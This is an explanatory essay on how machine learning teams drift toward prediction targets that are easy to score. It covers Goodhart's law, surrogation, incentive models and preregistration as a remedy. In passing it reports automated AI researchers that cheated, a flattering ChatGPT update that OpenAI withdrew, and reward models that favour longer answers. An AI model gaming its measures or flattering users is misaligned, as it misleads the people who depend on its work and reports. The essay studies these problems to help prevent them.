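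Interviews can still uncover work that would never have become a paper, such as the abandoned coeliac tool. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that researchers have little incentive to publish formulations that did not work. They reviewed four detailed accounts of how a model's task had changed, and believed these were among the only ones. All four projects ran into trouble during development or once people started using the model. Published accounts may therefore overrepresent memorable failures and leave out uneventful successes and ideas that a team quickly dropped.

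### Asking people to choose twice

Guerdan and colleagues also used vignettes, which don't rely on memory because people choose a target during the interview. The healthcare vignette was about finding the most seriously ill emergency patients and had five possible targets: admission to hospital, a return to the emergency room within three days, death in hospital, a 12-hour stay, and admission to intensive care within 12 hours. The education vignette was about finding school pupils at academic risk, with targets such as dropping out, low final-year grades and suspension.

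The procedure had four steps:

1. The interviewer described the purpose, the available inputs and the possible targets, including how common each outcome was.
2. The participant said which targets would be better or worse choices.
3. The interviewer showed a plot of how well models predicted each target.
4. The participant judged the targets again, and the last two steps were repeated with further plots.

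The first answer is valuable because the person gives it before seeing any scores. One data scientist objected to length of stay because staff shortages and crowding can also keep people in an emergency room for 12 hours. That objection was based on knowledge of hospitals, not on how well a model performed.

If someone changes their mind after seeing a plot, though, the cause could be the plot or being asked the same question again. A comparison group that answered twice without seeing a plot would help separate the two. Between interviews, the researchers also added measures such as sensitivity, after several participants showed interest in them, and described the planned use of the model in more detail. These changes were reasonable for exploring how people think, but participants saw different evidence, so their answers cannot reliably show how often people change their minds.

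Participants also had no dataset to explore. Guerdan and colleagues learned how data scientists check individual records through participants' stories about past projects, not through the vignettes. The essay-scoring team had printed out essays and asked former teachers to explain the marks. Data scientists who can examine records this way may find faults in a target that they would miss in an interview.

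### What experiments add

Guo and colleagues assigned interfaces at random, so their experiment is better evidence of cause than a vignette. People's choices differed between interfaces, but their ratings of those choices did not. If professionals are equally unaware of how a score influences them, interviews will not reveal that influence. The experiment avoided this problem because its software recorded which targets people built, clicked on or hovered over.

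The experiment gave up a good deal of realism in return. On average, participants spent less than seven minutes on the task without recommendations and less than five with the Pareto interface. The groups were also fairly small, though larger than in *Who Leads?*, an earlier account of this research with 20 participants. By a standard approximation, a simple comparison needs this many people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

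n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the size of the difference, measured like Hedges' g. With 24 people in each group, d has to be about 0.81 to be detected reliably. This may partly explain why the gap of 0.75 in participant-judged relevance between people without recommendations and Pareto users fell just short of significance.

Guo and colleagues used students because it is hard to recruit many experts in a specialised field. Professionals are easier to find for general tasks. *An Evaluation-Focused Framework for Visualization Recommendation Algorithms* (2021) describes a remote study of software that suggests charts. Of the 72 participants, who each received a $10 gift card, 32 worked in industry. A study of sepsis targets would need clinicians, who are harder to recruit.

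The Tempo case studies involved professionals working on their own problems, but the tool's designers took part in the work. In the readmission project, the team's data scientists also co-wrote the paper. People who hope a tool will start useful discussions may notice those discussions more readily than the ones it interrupts. The designers kept no logs of what people did in the software, so the evidence is mainly the models and people's comments. Sivaraman and colleagues chose case studies because success is hard to quantify in real projects, and they call for a longer and more controlled evaluation.

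### What stored records can reveal

Records do not depend on memory and can cover many more decisions. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) uses 300 past experiments on a large recommendation system to find metrics that can stand in for daily active users. Each experiment lasted 30 days, and the researchers averaged daily users over the last seven days to represent the long-term result. Researchers can use an archive like this to check how closely a metric follows daily use, but not whether daily use reflects what the company or its users want. They would also miss harm that takes a year to appear.

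Researchers could use a code repository to find the day a team changed its target, and saved evaluation files to find the score it had just seen. If changes often came soon after low scores, that would suggest a link. But the reason for a change might have come up in a meeting, and people try many things without saving them. Even the number of commits (saved changes to code) can differ substantially depending on the tool used to analyse the repository, according to research that Guerdan and colleagues cite.

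AI agents could make such research easier, because software can save every attempt, including the failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, for example, could count how often their automated researchers cheated.

### Who wrote down the original goal?

The fieldwork and interviews concern real purposes, but much of what we know about those purposes comes from accounts given afterward. In the vignettes and experiments, the purpose is written down from the start, but the researchers invented it and nobody's job depends on it. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system should do and for whom, offers a way to record real purposes early.

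In *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) list 59 concerns for teams to discuss, covering objectives, user experience, infrastructure, the model and the data. They discussed an earlier list of 45 concerns with three data scientists, two developers and three project leads. They then tried versions of the approach in two university courses, with practitioners, and in two case studies at a large Brazilian e-commerce company.

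Over these trials, participants came to see the approach as easier to use and more useful. Those ratings do not measure whether anyone still followed the specifications after the first disappointing score. Villamizar and colleagues also cite research showing that teams rarely build machine learning systems from comprehensive specifications, and that data scientists often make most of the decisions. A researcher who wants to compare a final target with the original goal may therefore find no written record of that goal.

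Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use a notation that makes it clearer what a team has changed:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for assumptions about the world, S for the system's specification, and R for the requirements. The formula means that the system will meet the requirements if the assumptions hold and it behaves as specified. After a failure, a team can change any of the three. In the researchers' simulations, a car sometimes failed to brake for pedestrians, including children. Retraining its detector on more images of children would change S. Stating that the car should not operate in extreme fog would change D. Allowing it to brake later would change R.

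These terms help distinguish several of the earlier revisions. The clinicians' colleagues who excluded patients already on vasopressors narrowed D to the cases where a prediction could help. The data scientist who deleted borderline credit scores also narrowed D, but to conditions the company could not have created in practice. Switching from heart to kidney outcomes changed only S if the requirement was to predict some complication of diabetes, but it changed R if the requirement was to predict heart disease. An outsider cannot tell which happened without a record of R from before the switch. Bennaceur and colleagues demonstrated their framework in a driving simulator, so we don't yet know how working teams would use it.

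### A study that could tell learning from drift

A better study would give real teams a written purpose and vary when they see scores. Each team might be a data scientist and a domain expert working with real records for several days. Before opening the data, they would write down what the system is for and which target they would choose.

The researchers would then randomly assign teams to see scores early or late. Early teams would see a score whenever they trained a model. Late teams could examine the records, definitions and missing values, but would have to rank their preferred targets before seeing any scores. The researchers would then ask them to reconsider their rankings once, to measure how much the request alone changes them. After that, late teams would see scores and could revise their rankings again. Both groups would have the same total time. In some datasets, the most relevant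 target should also be easy to predict, so that the result does not depend on a built-in trade-off between relevance and ease of prediction.

Outside experts would rate how well each final target fits the team's original purpose, without knowing the scores or which group the team was in. Several experts should rate each target, because even people who know a subject may disagree, as Guo and colleagues' student raters often did. After submitting their ratings, the experts would see the scores and say which models they would prefer to use.

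| Early teams' targets, compared with late teams' | Models that experts prefer after seeing scores | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Less relevant | Late teams' | Early scores lead teams to worse targets |
| Less relevant | Early teams' | Early scores lead teams to a worthwhile compromise |
| About equally relevant | Neither group's | The timing of scores matters little |
| More relevant | Early teams' | Early scores help teams find better targets |

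The third result would need further analysis. If late teams moved to more predictable targets as soon as they saw scores, then scores affect the choice of target regardless of when teams see them. If neither group moved, professionals may resist performance bias better than students do. The fourth result would support Guerdan and colleagues' case for improvising.

To identify goal drift, the researchers would also ask every team to restate its purpose at the end. If a team has changed its purpose and can explain why, it has made a decision, which experts can then judge. A team's goal has probably drifted if it repeats its original purpose but has chosen a target that no longer fits it and gives no reason.

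Such a study would be expensive. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 0.75 would take 28 teams per group, and a difference of 0.5 would take 63 per group, or 252 professionals in all. Writing down the purpose might also make teams stick to it more closely than usual. To test for this, the researchers could instead record the purpose for some teams in a private interview with the person who commissioned the system, and check whether those teams' targets move further from it.

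## Why do goals drift toward what is easy to measure?

A study like this could detect goal drift, but we would need other kinds of evidence to explain it. Researchers in statistics, economics, accounting and philosophy have described four possible causes. People may be right to trust a clear number more than a vague judgement. Their pay or reputation may depend on the number. They may mistake the number for what it is meant to measure, or they may gradually come to value it for its own sake. A project can have more than one of these causes, and a remedy for one may not affect another.

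| Explanation | Why people favour what they can measure | What should reduce the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | They have better information about it | Better evidence about relevance |
| Incentives | They gain from a higher score | Changing what the organisation rewards |
| Surrogation | They treat the measure as the goal without noticing | Several measures, or a say in choosing the goal |
| Value capture | They now care about the measure itself | Rethinking what they value, since a better measure may not interest them |

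### Giving less weight to a vague judgement

Relevance is hard to judge, and the student raters who helped Guo and colleagues agreed with each other only moderately. A performance score is much more consistent, because software that tests the same model on the same data gets the same result.

Someone who cares equally about relevance and performance should therefore give less weight to an impression of relevance than to a measured score. How much less depends on reliability, the share of a signal's variance that reflects real differences rather than error. Suppose the true values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are normal and independent of the true values. Then:

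best estimate of the true value = reliability × observed value

In an invented example, relevance and performance are independent, impressions of relevance have a reliability of 0.5, and performance scores have a reliability of 0.95. One target appears to be 1 unit above average on relevance and average on performance. Another appears average on relevance and 0.8 above average on performance. Their estimated total values are:

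- first target: 0.5 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.50
- second target: 0.5 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76

The first target looks better at first glance, but a careful chooser picks the second. From outside, this would look just like performance bias.

If noise is the cause, better evidence about relevance should change the choice. Averaging the ratings of four judges with equally large but independent errors would give a reliability of 0.8. If that average still put the first target at +1, the target would be worth 0.80 and would be chosen.

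The calculation assumes that relevance and performance can be added together. But accurate predictions of something irrelevant are of little use, so a careful practitioner might rule out targets below some minimum relevance before comparing scores.

Evidence also suggests that people do not discount unreliable information this carefully. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* describes an experiment in which nearly everyone gave a proxy more weight than expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, would justify. The bias was large enough to cause substantial losses in a simulated policy decision. The results best fitted the idea that people weight a proxy by the general importance of the objective behind it, without working out how much of that objective a change in the proxy would bring. For instance, a hospital manager who thinks health matters more than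 money might give a health score a large weight, however loosely it tracks health.

This mistake could lead people to favour any number on a screen, including a rough estimate of relevance. It may partly explain why participants in Guo and colleagues' study chose more relevant targets when the software displayed such an estimate.

### When only one part of the job earns a bonus

A person can also know that relevance matters and still neglect it because other things are rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built an economic model of jobs with several tasks. One of their examples was a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure.

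In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer sees only an imperfect signal x of the results. The employer pays:

wage = α × x + β

Here β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured performance. In the simplest version, an hour of work is equally tiring on either task, so the worker puts every hour into the one that pays more. If the employer can measure only one of the two tasks, any bonus for that task draws all the effort away from the other.

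The model allows for workers who willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed salary, so it does not assume that people are lazy. These workers don't mind how they divide their time, so they divide it as the employer wishes. A bonus makes them work more, but it also gives them a reason to care how they divide their time.

Suppose a data scientist will happily work 40 hours a week, and a project's value equals the hours spent checking the target multiplied by the hours spent improving the model. On a fixed salary, the data scientist can spend 20 hours on each, which gives a value of 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for a higher AUROC might increase the total to 50 hours, but the data scientist would spend all 50 improving the model, which gives a value of 0 × 50 = 0.

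Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this form is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the worker doesn't mind financial risk.

Effort is not always so easy to move from one task to another. In a more general version, the employer should offer a bonus only if the following quantity is positive:

B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, and d is how much effort on the unmeasured task is displaced by each extra unit of effort on the measured one. If an extra hour spent on the score displaces half an hour of checking, and checking is worth twice as much per hour, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the best bonus is zero. But d can be negative, because work on one task sometimes makes the other easier. A data scientist who studies a model's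 errors to raise its score may also find faults in the target, and a bonus would then do less harm and might even help.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence that fits the model. Franchisees, who benefit if their restaurant becomes more valuable, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit, which makes sense if the company did not want them to neglect the restaurant's long-term value. But chains may have had other reasons for paying managers a salary.

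An employer can also respond by appointing a different manager. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that when a company can measure one activity better than another, it may do best to appoint a manager biased toward the one it measures less well. By the same reasoning, a team whose bonuses depend on AUROC might want a leader who cares about relevance more than seems reasonable.

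Financial incentives cannot be the only reason people favour measurable goals. The students in Guo and colleagues' experiment showed performance bias even though their pay, a $20 gift card, was for their time. They may still have wanted to look competent in front of the researcher.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Surrogation does not require a reward. A manager who surrogates will pursue a higher customer survey score because they believe the score is customer satisfaction.

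Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal. Surrogation was more common when managers were paid according to a single measure of a strategic goal than when they were paid according to several measures of the same goal. The researchers had predicted this from attribute substitution, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's theory that people often answer a hard question by answering an easier one without noticing the switch. Several measures may help because they sometimes conflict, which reminds people that none of them is the goal.

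In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi and colleagues then tested whether having a say in the strategy would reduce surrogation. Taking part in choosing the strategy did reduce it, but to the researchers' surprise, they found no reduction from deliberating about the strategy without making the choice. They concluded that involvement in the choice itself was both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation.

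This suggests that inviting data scientists to a meeting about a machine learning system's purpose may achieve little if someone else has already decided that purpose. But choosing a measure is different from choosing the goal behind it. The car-finance teams had picked their own proxy, and an analyst still explained the project's failure in terms of credit scores.

Later research studied surrogation separately from pay. The experiment behind *Surrogation*, a research talk on measurement and mental effort, found that simply having a measure present led managers to surrogate. It also supported the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. Guo and colleagues explain performance bias in much the same way. They suggest that because scores are easier to compare than relevance, people may show a "streetlight effect", searching where it is easiest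 to look.

Measures may be easier to think about than strategy because they seem more concrete, and brain imaging gives this some support. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active when people processed phrases about measures than when they processed phrases about strategy. This difference in brain activity does not establish that concreteness is why people substitute measures for strategy.

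To test whether an employee has mistaken the measure for the goal (surrogation) or is responding to incentives, a manager could ask which of two options better serves the goal, with nothing at stake. An employee who favours the measure only for the bonus should still answer correctly, but one who is surrogating will name the option with the higher score.

The accounting experiments concern business strategy, and data scientists may behave differently. They often build their own measures, which could make them more aware of the flaws but also more attached to the measures.

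### Coming to want the number itself

Someone who surrogates still wants the original goal but no longer notices that the measure differs from it. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how what a person wants can itself change. A person starts with rich and subtle values, then enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number. Over time, the simplified version replaces the original values in the person's reasoning. For example, someone who buys a fitness tracker to become healthier may end up caring about step counts, and a student who loved learning may come to care about grades.

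Nguyen thinks people favor such numbers because their clarity makes it easier to decide what to do and to justify decisions to others. Institutions also design them to be understood far from where they originated, so they leave out local detail. An AUROC lets a hospital executive compare ten projects without knowing much about any of them, but only because it leaves out whatever makes a target suitable for a particular clinic. People who adopt such a measure as their own value let an institution decide what matters to them and stop adjusting their values in response to experience.

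In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores are enjoyable in games but often deadening at work. Players take on a game's goal temporarily, for the sake of the activity it makes possible, and can drop it when the game ends. A climber may try hard to reach the top of a rock because the attempt is absorbing, without believing that the top has much value. Institutional metrics are harder to drop because jobs, money and status depend on them and because everyone uses the same ones.

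If value capture has happened, telling people about a flaw in the measure will not be enough to change their goal. Suppose a data scientist learns that a cost label understates the needs of Black patients. If they were only surrogating, they should see this as a mistake and want to fix it, but if their values had changed, they might ask only whether the fix would lower the score.

Nguyen argues from examples and philosophical analysis, so how often this drift affects people who build models is unknown. It is also hard to distinguish from healthy change. Someone who never exercised may start by counting steps, come to love walking and have better values as a result. Nguyen objects less to adopting a simple measure than to letting it replace further thought about what one values.

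### Turning measurement into prediction

The way a field describes its work can encourage goals to drift even if nobody in the field has bad motives. In *The predictive reframing of machine learning applications* (2022), the philosopher Alexander Mussgnug argues that machine learning researchers routinely turn problems of measurement into problems of prediction.

Mussgnug's main example is the use of machine learning to estimate poverty. Survey teams can visit only some places, so researchers train a model to predict survey results for the rest from other data, such as satellite images. If the researchers think of this as measuring poverty, they have to ask whether both the survey and the model's estimates capture what it means to be poor. If they think of it as predicting a survey result, they can call the model successful when its predictions match the survey, and whether the survey measures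 poverty well seems to be someone else's responsibility.

This change of goal can happen before anyone sees a score. It also makes a good score more persuasive, because the researchers are now asking only the question they can use the score to answer. Mussgnug does not think the method requires this change. Researchers could treat a trained model as a measuring instrument and examine its validity as they would with a thermometer or a questionnaire.

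Guerdan and colleagues also treat measurement and prediction as separate activities, but they found data scientists doing both. Their interviewees often worried about whether a target represented what they wanted it to. Mussgnug's argument therefore seems to describe a strong tendency in how the field presents its work better than what every practitioner thinks.

### When the measure fails and the goal stays the same

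Goodhart's law, which people often cite to explain all of these problems, is about what happens to a measure. It doesn't cover the changes in people that surrogation and value capture describe. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the familiar version, about measures that become targets.

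Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which this can happen.

**Regressional** failures come from noise. If a measure equals the true goal plus random error, the highest scores tend to include large errors as well as real merit. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who picks basketball players by height alone misses better players who are shorter. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any imperfect measure, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest of the four to overcome, by using Bayes' rule. Both are right in a sense, because multiplying a score by its reliability, as in the example of the two targets, applies Bayes' rule to correct the estimate but leaves the noise in the measurement.

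**Extremal** failures happen when people push a measure beyond the range in which it worked. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary winds but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. Anyone who used those readings to predict damage would underestimate it in the worst storms.

**Causal** failures happen when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example about training language models. If better answers tend to be longer because they contain more information, a model that scores answers may learn to reward length. Training on its scores will then produce longer answers that are no better.

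**Adversarial** failures involve other people with their own aims. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how the government in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

Only the last of these requires anyone to game the system. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition that included it would cover a great deal. The objection matters for goal drift because noise is present even when nobody is putting pressure on a measure.

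In all four cases, people can keep their original goal. For instance, when bad search results raised Bing's query count, its executives still wanted satisfied users, so they looked for a better measure. If people no longer want what the measure stood for, they don't have that reason to replace it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Optimising the measure is more likely to backfire when this distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are more common.

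Suppose that 1 in 100 candidate targets has a hidden fault that leaks the answer into the model's inputs and produces a nearly perfect score. A team that tries five targets has about a 5% chance of including a faulty one. A team whose software tries 500 has a more than 99% chance, and if it picks the target with the highest score, it will almost certainly pick a faulty one. The measure is equally reliable for both teams, so the second team's risk is higher only because it tries more targets.

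### Christiano's argument about getting what we measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applies this concern to society as a whole in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well when people can quickly see whether they have succeeded. A campaign can test messages to find out which ones persuade voters to support its candidate. Helping voters work out whether the candidate would make society better is much harder, because no quick result would show which kind of help had worked. Similarly, a police force can more easily see whether reported crime has fallen than whether it has prevented crime.

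Christiano argues that machine learning makes it much easier to search through huge numbers of possible actions, so society will get better and better at reaching measurable goals while goals that are harder to measure fall further behind. This could happen even if nobody's values changed and everyone understood the limits of the measures, because the best tools would work only on goals that provide feedback.

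People would notice some of the problems and respond by improving the measures or adding rules. Christiano expects that to work for a while, much as OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot update after the problem became obvious. But as the systems became more complicated, people would find it harder to work out fixes themselves. They would increasingly choose fixes by trial and error too, judging them by some other measurable result.

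The argument is a forecast based on reasoning rather than data, and it depends heavily on whether people can keep finding good measures of what they care about. If AI systems help people understand long-term consequences, the gap could narrow. But people would need to judge whether that help was any good, which is also hard to measure.

### Why a team might still want more measurement

People can also be biased when they pursue a goal without measuring it. A recruiter may expect applicants to do well mostly because they resemble the recruiter, and a doctor may judge who needs help by who complains most effectively. The consumer goods company's hiring score had serious problems, but managers' intuitions about applicants were not obviously fairer.

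Written measures also give outsiders something to challenge. Obermeyer and colleagues could examine the care-management algorithm because its developer had set a definite target, and they used other measures to show what was wrong with that target. If staff had chosen patients by instinct with the same bias, it would have been harder for a researcher to establish what the staff were trying to select for.

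MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* argues that critics blame metrics for the failings of the people in charge, which it compares to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. That is a fair reply when a manager has set a foolish bonus, because the manager could have set a different one. It is less convincing against the research on surrogation, which suggests that a measure can mislead people even when no manager has attached a reward to it.

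*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) takes a position between the two, arguing that metrics are useful for understanding systems and motivating people, but that applying them naively can distort a system and even undermine its original goal. Several of the explanations for drift also suggest that more measurement could help. If noise is the problem, a team can collect more relevance judgments. If surrogation is the problem, adding a second or third measure may make people less likely to confuse any one of them with the purpose.

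## How can a team revise a goal after seeing results without fooling itself?

More measurement can also mislead a team. The more targets it scores, the more likely one of them is to score well by luck.

### The luckiest of twenty targets

Suppose a team has 20 candidate targets and will accept any with a measured AUROC of at least 0.70. Its models have a true AUROC of 0.65 on every target. Because the test data are limited, each measured score contains a random error with a standard error (roughly its typical size) of 0.03. A target passes only if its score is too high by at least 0.05, or 0.05 / 0.03 = 1.67 standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each target has a 4.78% chance of passing.

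A team that had picked one target in advance would therefore accept it wrongly about one time in 20. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 targets passes is much higher:

1 − (1 − 0.0478)²⁰ ≈ 0.62

The best of the 20 will score about 0.706 on average, so a team that reports this figure will typically overstate its model's performance by almost 0.06.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because a team usually tests all its targets on the same people. If the errors were identical, all 20 targets would pass or fail together, and the chance would fall back to about 5%. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would be about 33%. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, studied a similar effect in 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared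 with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. They calculated that this similarity lets people test about four times as many models with the same reliability. But those models all predicted the same labels, and targets such as death and length of stay may have much less in common.

Identical models can rank differently by chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. The researchers submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1052 and 1069. The gap was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

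The team can correct this error by testing its winning target on new patients. The earlier luck does not carry over, so the expected score is 0.65 again. The new data work only once, because a team that chooses another target after a disappointing result is selecting on those data too.

Testing on fresh data does not correct a poor choice of what to predict. In the care-management case, new patients' costs would have been just as poor a guide to their needs. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, about how widely social media posts spread. A model can be almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, while a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. Few posts reach ten, so a model could be almost 100% accurate by predicting that none will.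 It would be just as accurate on new posts, but it still wouldn't help anyone identify which ones will spread.

### What happens when clinical trials switch outcomes

Medical researchers have long faced this temptation. Before a trial starts, they are supposed to name its primary endpoint, the outcome by which they will judge the treatment, and enter it in a public register. Replacing it later is called outcome switching.

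The choice of outcome can determine the result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, where 1 means no difference between the groups. The p-value ranged from below 0.001, very strong evidence of a difference, to 0.89, almost no evidence.

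Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their original plans and found that 58 had misreported outcomes. The trial reports included an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without disclosing that they were new. The researchers counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the report disclosed the change.

*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* covers 389 trials, of which 130 had changed a primary outcome between registration and publication. Those trials reported effects 16% larger than the others. The difference is consistent with researchers switching to outcomes that made the treatment look better, but the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways. Prieto and colleagues also caution that changing an outcome does not prove bias, since the timing of the change and the reason for it matter.

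In *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, Evans (2007) suggests asking where the information prompting the change came from, whether anyone has reviewed the trial's data on the endpoint, and who is deciding. A change is most credible when the reason comes from outside the trial and the people deciding have not seen its results. For example, researchers may learn from another study that a different outcome is a better sign of recovery.

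A machine learning team cannot follow this rule completely, because it needs scores to build a model at all. But Evans also describes an option that would suit such a team. In a large trial, researchers can use the first stage of the data to choose an endpoint, then test it only on data collected afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies this idea to research on language models. The researchers developed their analysis on 14 models, registered the plan on 25 March 2026, and then tested it on six models released later, so they could not have fitted their choices to those six.

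### Would a fixed plan prevent learning?

Registering a plan before seeing results is called preregistration. Hofman and colleagues propose a two-part form for predictive modelling. Before training, a team writes down its research question, target, data, metrics and baselines. Before testing, it describes the finished model, says whether anyone has already used the test data, and lists any changes to the first part.

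People often cannot choose a good target until they have worked with a model, so a fixed plan can stop them from finding one. It would have stopped the vets who helped define diabetes in animals, who needed 20 to 30 rounds of looking at mistakes, and the experts who used Tempo, who found better questions by criticising poor prototypes.

*Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) points out that preregistration leaves researchers free to explore further, as long as they separate what they planned from what they found along the way. For the same reason, Hofman and colleagues' form has a field for changes, where a team is expected to explain a new target but doesn't have to give it up.

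People may still follow a plan too rigidly. The researchers watched six doctoral students use the form to predict teenage depression from a survey with 12 possible target variables. One student planned to fill in missing answers with the average, later decided the most common answer would be better, but kept to the original plan. Yet three of the six described ways of reusing the test data if the score disappointed them, which the form should have discouraged. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the form changed anyone's behaviour, although several students needed reminders to commit to a choice before training.

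The students in the study first received data in which the researchers had shuffled the target columns. They could see how common each answer was and how much data was missing, but not which targets the inputs predicted well. A team on an ordinary project could shuffle its targets the same way, then examine its records and rank the targets by relevance before any score can influence the ranking.

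Preregistration takes time, and AI publications have not generally required it, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). Hofman and colleagues recognise that a team can preregister a metric that is a poor proxy for success. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, partly addresses this by asking developers to define what a test is meant to measure and to state whether they registered its design.

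### Four questions about a new goal

A well-documented change of goal can still be a mistake. Four questions help to tell whether a team has learned something or drifted.

**Would the team defend the new goal without knowing how well the model scored on it?** The decision to leave out patients already on vasopressors passes this test because clinicians already know who is on these drugs. The diabetes project's switch from heart to kidney outcomes fails because the data scientist made it after finding kidney outcomes easier to predict. A goal that fails can still be justified. The case for a six-hour sepsis warning over a twelve-hour one also depends on the scores, but clinicians can say before seeing them how much extra reliability would make up for the lost time.

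The team should have a reason from the domain to prefer the new target over the old one. Kidney disease is a serious complication of diabetes, but so is heart disease, so seriousness does not justify switching the target from heart disease to kidney disease. Crowding can keep people in an emergency room for 12 hours, which is a good reason to prefer another measure of how ill they are, whatever the scores.

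A team can check whether the new goal improves an independent measure of the purpose. Suppose a model trained on the old target and one trained on the new target each select 100 patients for extra care. Nurses who do not know which model chose whom judge that 45 of the first group and 60 of the second need it. Luck alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so the new target is probably better even if the new model's AUROC is lower. The tutoring team's reading tests were a check of this kind. The measure stops being independent if the team uses it to choose among many targets, because one of them may score well by luck.

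De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, would add a comparison with what the organisation already does. If 65 of every 100 patients whom doctors refer are in need, the new model improves on the old one but not on the doctors.

**Did the people affected agree?** Asking them may reveal harms that the records don't show. In the car-finance project, this would include asking people with credit scores just below 500. But agreement alone is weak evidence. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the flattering version of ChatGPT, and people affected by the same system often want different things.

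### Keeping a record of goal changes

A dated record makes these questions easier to answer later, when memories have faded. For an invented sepsis project, an entry might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March |
| Old goal | Warn of sepsis 12 hours ahead |
| New goal | Warn of sepsis 6 hours ahead |
| Reason | Doctors say 6 hours is enough time to test and treat |
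| Scores already seen | AUROC of 0.64 at 12 hours and 0.78 at 6 |
| Who decided | Head of the ward, on the data scientist's advice |
| What would reverse it | Alerts do not lead to earlier treatment |

Most of these items come from medical practice. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends that researchers state when and why they made every important change, because changes made after they know who received which treatment carry a greater risk of bias.

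Software teams can keep such a record with the tools they already use for code. For *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of how language models learn rules, the researchers saved their metrics, thresholds and predictions in version control before collecting or reading the relevant data. They added later changes as dated amendments and published both the failed and successful predictions.

A record is of little use if nobody reads it. The trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked had registered plans, and the journals had endorsed rules on reporting changes, but the journals published only 23 of the researchers' 58 letters of correction. Reading every change is also hard work. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* manually compared early and late register entries for 150 trials and found that only 10.6% of the outcomes in the latest entries were unchanged. Many of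 the changes only added detail, so a tool that flagged all of them would make the important ones hard to find.

Some software instead gives warnings during the work, such as Guo and colleagues' relevance estimates and Tempo's alert about models that rely on a few inputs. These warnings may prompt useful discussion, but a team still needs to write down what it decided.

### Guardrails and exchange rates

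A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse by more than a set amount while a team improves something else. For example, a team may try to catch more sepsis cases while sending staff no more than ten alerts a day. The team should set this limit before seeing results, because otherwise it can simply loosen the limit when a promising model breaks it.

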